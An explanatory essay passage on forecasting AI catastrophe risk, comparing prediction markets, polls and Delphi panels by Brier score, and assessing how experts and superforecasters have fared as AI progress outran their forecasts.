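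### Do 1% and 25% call for the same policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. The 2023 skeptic went further and wanted governments to respond the same way to a 1% chance of mass death as to a 25% chance. Greenblatt, from the worried side, similarly says people should do much the same things whether a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths.

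The skeptic is right about cheap measures, which are worth funding whether the risk is 1% or 25%. The death of 60% of humanity would mean about 4.8 billion deaths, so a 1% chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths and a 25% chance to 1.2 billion. Suppose a programme of audits and whistleblower protection costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. It would save 4.8 million expected lives at 1%, for about $2,100 each, and 120 million at 25%, for about $83 each. Most of the policies that the two teams endorsed are cheap measures of this kind.

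The argument fails for measures that would cause deaths. Suppose that a long halt to AI development also removes a tenth of the risk, but delays medicines that would have saved ten million people. If the risk is 25%, the halt saves twelve times as many people as die from the delay. If it is 1%, about twice as many people die from the delay as the halt saves.

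## Which methods and which camp have forecast better so far?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, but many forecasts on other questions can now be checked. Researchers have used them to compare the accuracy of prediction markets, polls and Delphi panels, and to test whether the people most worried about AI forecast better or worse than those least worried.

### The Brier score

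Most of these comparisons use the Brier score, which adds up a forecaster's squared errors on both possible outcomes. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, give the example of someone who puts an event at 70%, and so gives a 30% chance that it won't happen. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Saying 50% always earns 0.5. (The squared errors given earlier for pooling rules counted only one of the two outcomes, so they need doubling before anyone compares them with these.)

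Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98). If they say 90% instead, they expect 0.50.

The Brier score is much worse at judging forecasts of rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.12% scores 0.000003 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002. That difference is tiny compared with the typical scores of 0.15 to 0.3 in the experiments below, so a good Brier record is very little evidence that a person can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk.

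### Markets, polls and meetings

The Good Judgment Project, a team at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the largest experiments while competing from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers forecast political events weeks or months ahead.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and later see their Brier scores. Some polled forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The team polls' lead was largest early in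 long-running questions. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, puts the reduction in error at 10–20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*.

Dana and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by requiring 535 traders to state a probability every time they placed an order, so the market and the poll had the same people with the same information. The table shows how accurate each way of using their answers was on 113 questions.

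| Group forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Weighted and extremized average of stated probabilities | 0.210 |
| Market price combined with that weighted average | 0.210 |

The gap between the price and the weighted average could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but the combination beat the price more consistently (p = 0.004). The simple average did badly partly because it counted months-old answers as much as new ones. The same stated beliefs were clearly worse than the market or slightly better, depending on how the researchers averaged them.

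The choice of forecasters matters even more than the choice of method. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, with crowds of other forecasters more than three times as large.

| Brier score on 136 questions | Other forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
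| Team prediction poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters cut the error by about a fifth. Using a poll instead of a market made a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers beat the most sophisticated average of the larger crowd by 15%. (Many superforecasters chose their own system, so the comparison between the two methods is less reliable for them.)

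The superforecasters were no better calibrated than the others, since events that either group put at 70% happened about 70% of the time. But the superforecasters were better at discrimination, giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. Calibration alone is limited evidence of insight, because a person can achieve it by always quoting the historical average.

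Delphi panels have had less testing against the alternatives. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, divided 227 students into 44 small groups and asked them to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups (whose members write down an estimate, discuss it and then write down another), 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. With only eleven groups per method, these differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that clearly improved on averaging the members' first guesses. The test also put markets at a disadvantage, since the students had little private information to trade on. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, also reports a field experiment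 on long-term forecasting problems in which Delphi and markets did equally well.

Good Judgment's traders used play money, and Atanasov warned that thousands of people betting real money might do better. Newer evidence suggests that real-money markets can forecast very well under the right conditions. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) uses daily contracts on the exchange Kalshi, whose traders can read every public forecast before they bet. *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025) reports that in the 2024 US elections, none of the statistical models in one study beat the market on the headline contract, though some clearly did on less visible races. Markets on extinction lack two advantages of markets on tomorrow's temperature, which have many informed traders and settle within a day.

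None of these experiments included an adversarial collaboration, which doesn't usually produce a group forecast to score. But forecasting researchers may soon use one to examine their own evidence. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes a funded proposal that follows a 2024 reanalysis of the Good Judgment data. Critics objected that forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, which makes it harder to tell whether teams and training improved forecasts.

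AI models have also been tested against human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models about matched the superforecasters' median forecast on its running test of future events. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) found that professional forecasters still beat the bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, notes that some claims of parity come from testing models on questions that had already resolved, whose answers the models may have seen in training.

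### Experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament is the best chance so far to compare forecasts by people who disagree about AI risk. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to extinction by AI, while its superforecasters gave 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

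Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could explain. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for aggregation on questions like these, though even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

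On AI, both groups expected too little.

| Result | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

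The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

The experts did better on all four results. Each result favours them by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, which is 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the results were independent, an observer who started out trusting both groups equally would multiply these ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so the right figure is probably closer to 3 to 1, the ratio from a typical single question.

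Experts expected more progress in AI than superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. They weren't more accurate overall, partly because they expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Earlier, however, the participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had turned out to give lower probabilities of disaster.

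This is a weak test, however. The accuracy scores pool AI with subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Someone who always expects little to change would do well on those questions and badly on AI, and a single score can hide that difference. A score for the AI questions alone would be more relevant but would rest on very few questions.

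### How far AI has outrun the forecasts

Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have so far underestimated AI progress in a few striking cases, even though they knew, or could have found out, how much earlier forecasters had underestimated it.

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
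| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long it takes a human expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The programming result, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test then had 15 hard problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, but three between them. The task-length forecast, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026, was nearly out of date before the survey closed, rather than simply wrong.

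Events overtook the mathematical forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by the widest margin, since the question ran to 2040 and the proof came about fourteen months after the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance of a proof by 2040, and its early arrival doesn't show that this was wrong. But if that 60% were spread evenly over the years, at about 4% a year, the chance of a proof arriving as early as it did would have been only about 5%.

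Forecasters outside the panel have had similar trouble. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades ten predictions about what AI would not do that year. One was that AI would not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. By August the author thought this prediction had already failed, since a model had finished one of the games in about 50 hours.

People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, so most were in the concerned camp.

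| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

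These forecasters were close on most of the technical tests but underestimated revenue by nearly half. They also expected more public concern than there was. That mistake is revealing because one of the two camps' main disagreements is how well society will respond to AI.

These results do not show that the concerned camp forecasts AI better. Epoch's participants forecast about one year ahead and the tournament's about three, and Epoch had no comparable group of skeptics. Among Epoch's participants, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

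The institute's panel forecast in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months without an organised debate.

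### Does short-run skill carry over to 2100?

The median question in the Good Judgment tournament stayed open for 82 days, less than 1/300 of the time left until the end of the century.

Forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks, and the ranking of methods can change too. Atanasov and colleagues note that in the earlier experiment team polls beat the market when the answer was months away, but the two were about level in the last few weeks. Three years out, the typical participant in the 2022 tournament no longer did better than assuming nothing would change.

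There is a little evidence about much longer periods. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997, and he and his colleagues later scored them over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead in some subjects. But both subjects had a long history to learn from, and superhuman AI has none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly says that good short-term calibration does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

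Very small probabilities are a separate problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought superforecasters might know too little about the subject and experts might be biased towards alarm. We can't tell which from the resolved questions, because they mostly test skill at forecasting trends and ordinary political events.

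The public did so much worse than the experts and superforecasters on near-term questions that its estimates of AI risk deserve less weight. Those two groups also disagree about the risk, but their records are too similar to show which group's estimates deserve more weight.

### Should the surprises change anyone's view of catastrophe?

The concerned camp can argue that the skeptics' low risk estimates depended on AI developing slowly. In 2023, the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future only in 2450, and one of the skeptics' main arguments was that 2100 is too soon. If people who share that outlook keep expecting AI advances to come later than they do, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries belongs in this one. Faster progress also leaves governments less time to adapt.

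Skeptics can reply that they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so its early arrival doesn't overturn their view of the future. In 2023, the median skeptic said that an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem would not change their estimate of the risk, so skeptics who keep the same estimate now are being consistent. Benchmarks can also exaggerate AI's abilities. A comment on the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions cites a METR finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written software repairs that pass the SWE-bench tests.

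The point about benchmarks is partly right, but it can't explain why revenue was nearly twice the forecast, which suggests that businesses and consumers found the products worth paying for. The argument about 2100 is stronger, but it covers only whether powerful AI arrives by then. A skeptic who expected it in 2090 was counting on decades of preparation that may not be available.

The panel's answers give a rough idea of how much someone's risk estimate should change when they change their mind about the speed of AI progress. In 2026 the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone who accepts those figures put the chance of rapid progress at 20% a year ago and puts it at 60% now. Their overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. If the median skeptic's estimate rose in the same proportion,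 it would go from 0.12% to about 0.23%.

So a skeptic who has been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress should probably raise their estimate of the risk to about twice what it was, but that leaves nearly all of the gap with the concerned camp's 20%. Closing the rest would take surprises about whether AI systems develop dangerous goals and whether people can stop them, and almost none of the resolved questions covered either.

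More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply an observer's odds in favour of the experts by nine, while a no would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by only about 1.1.
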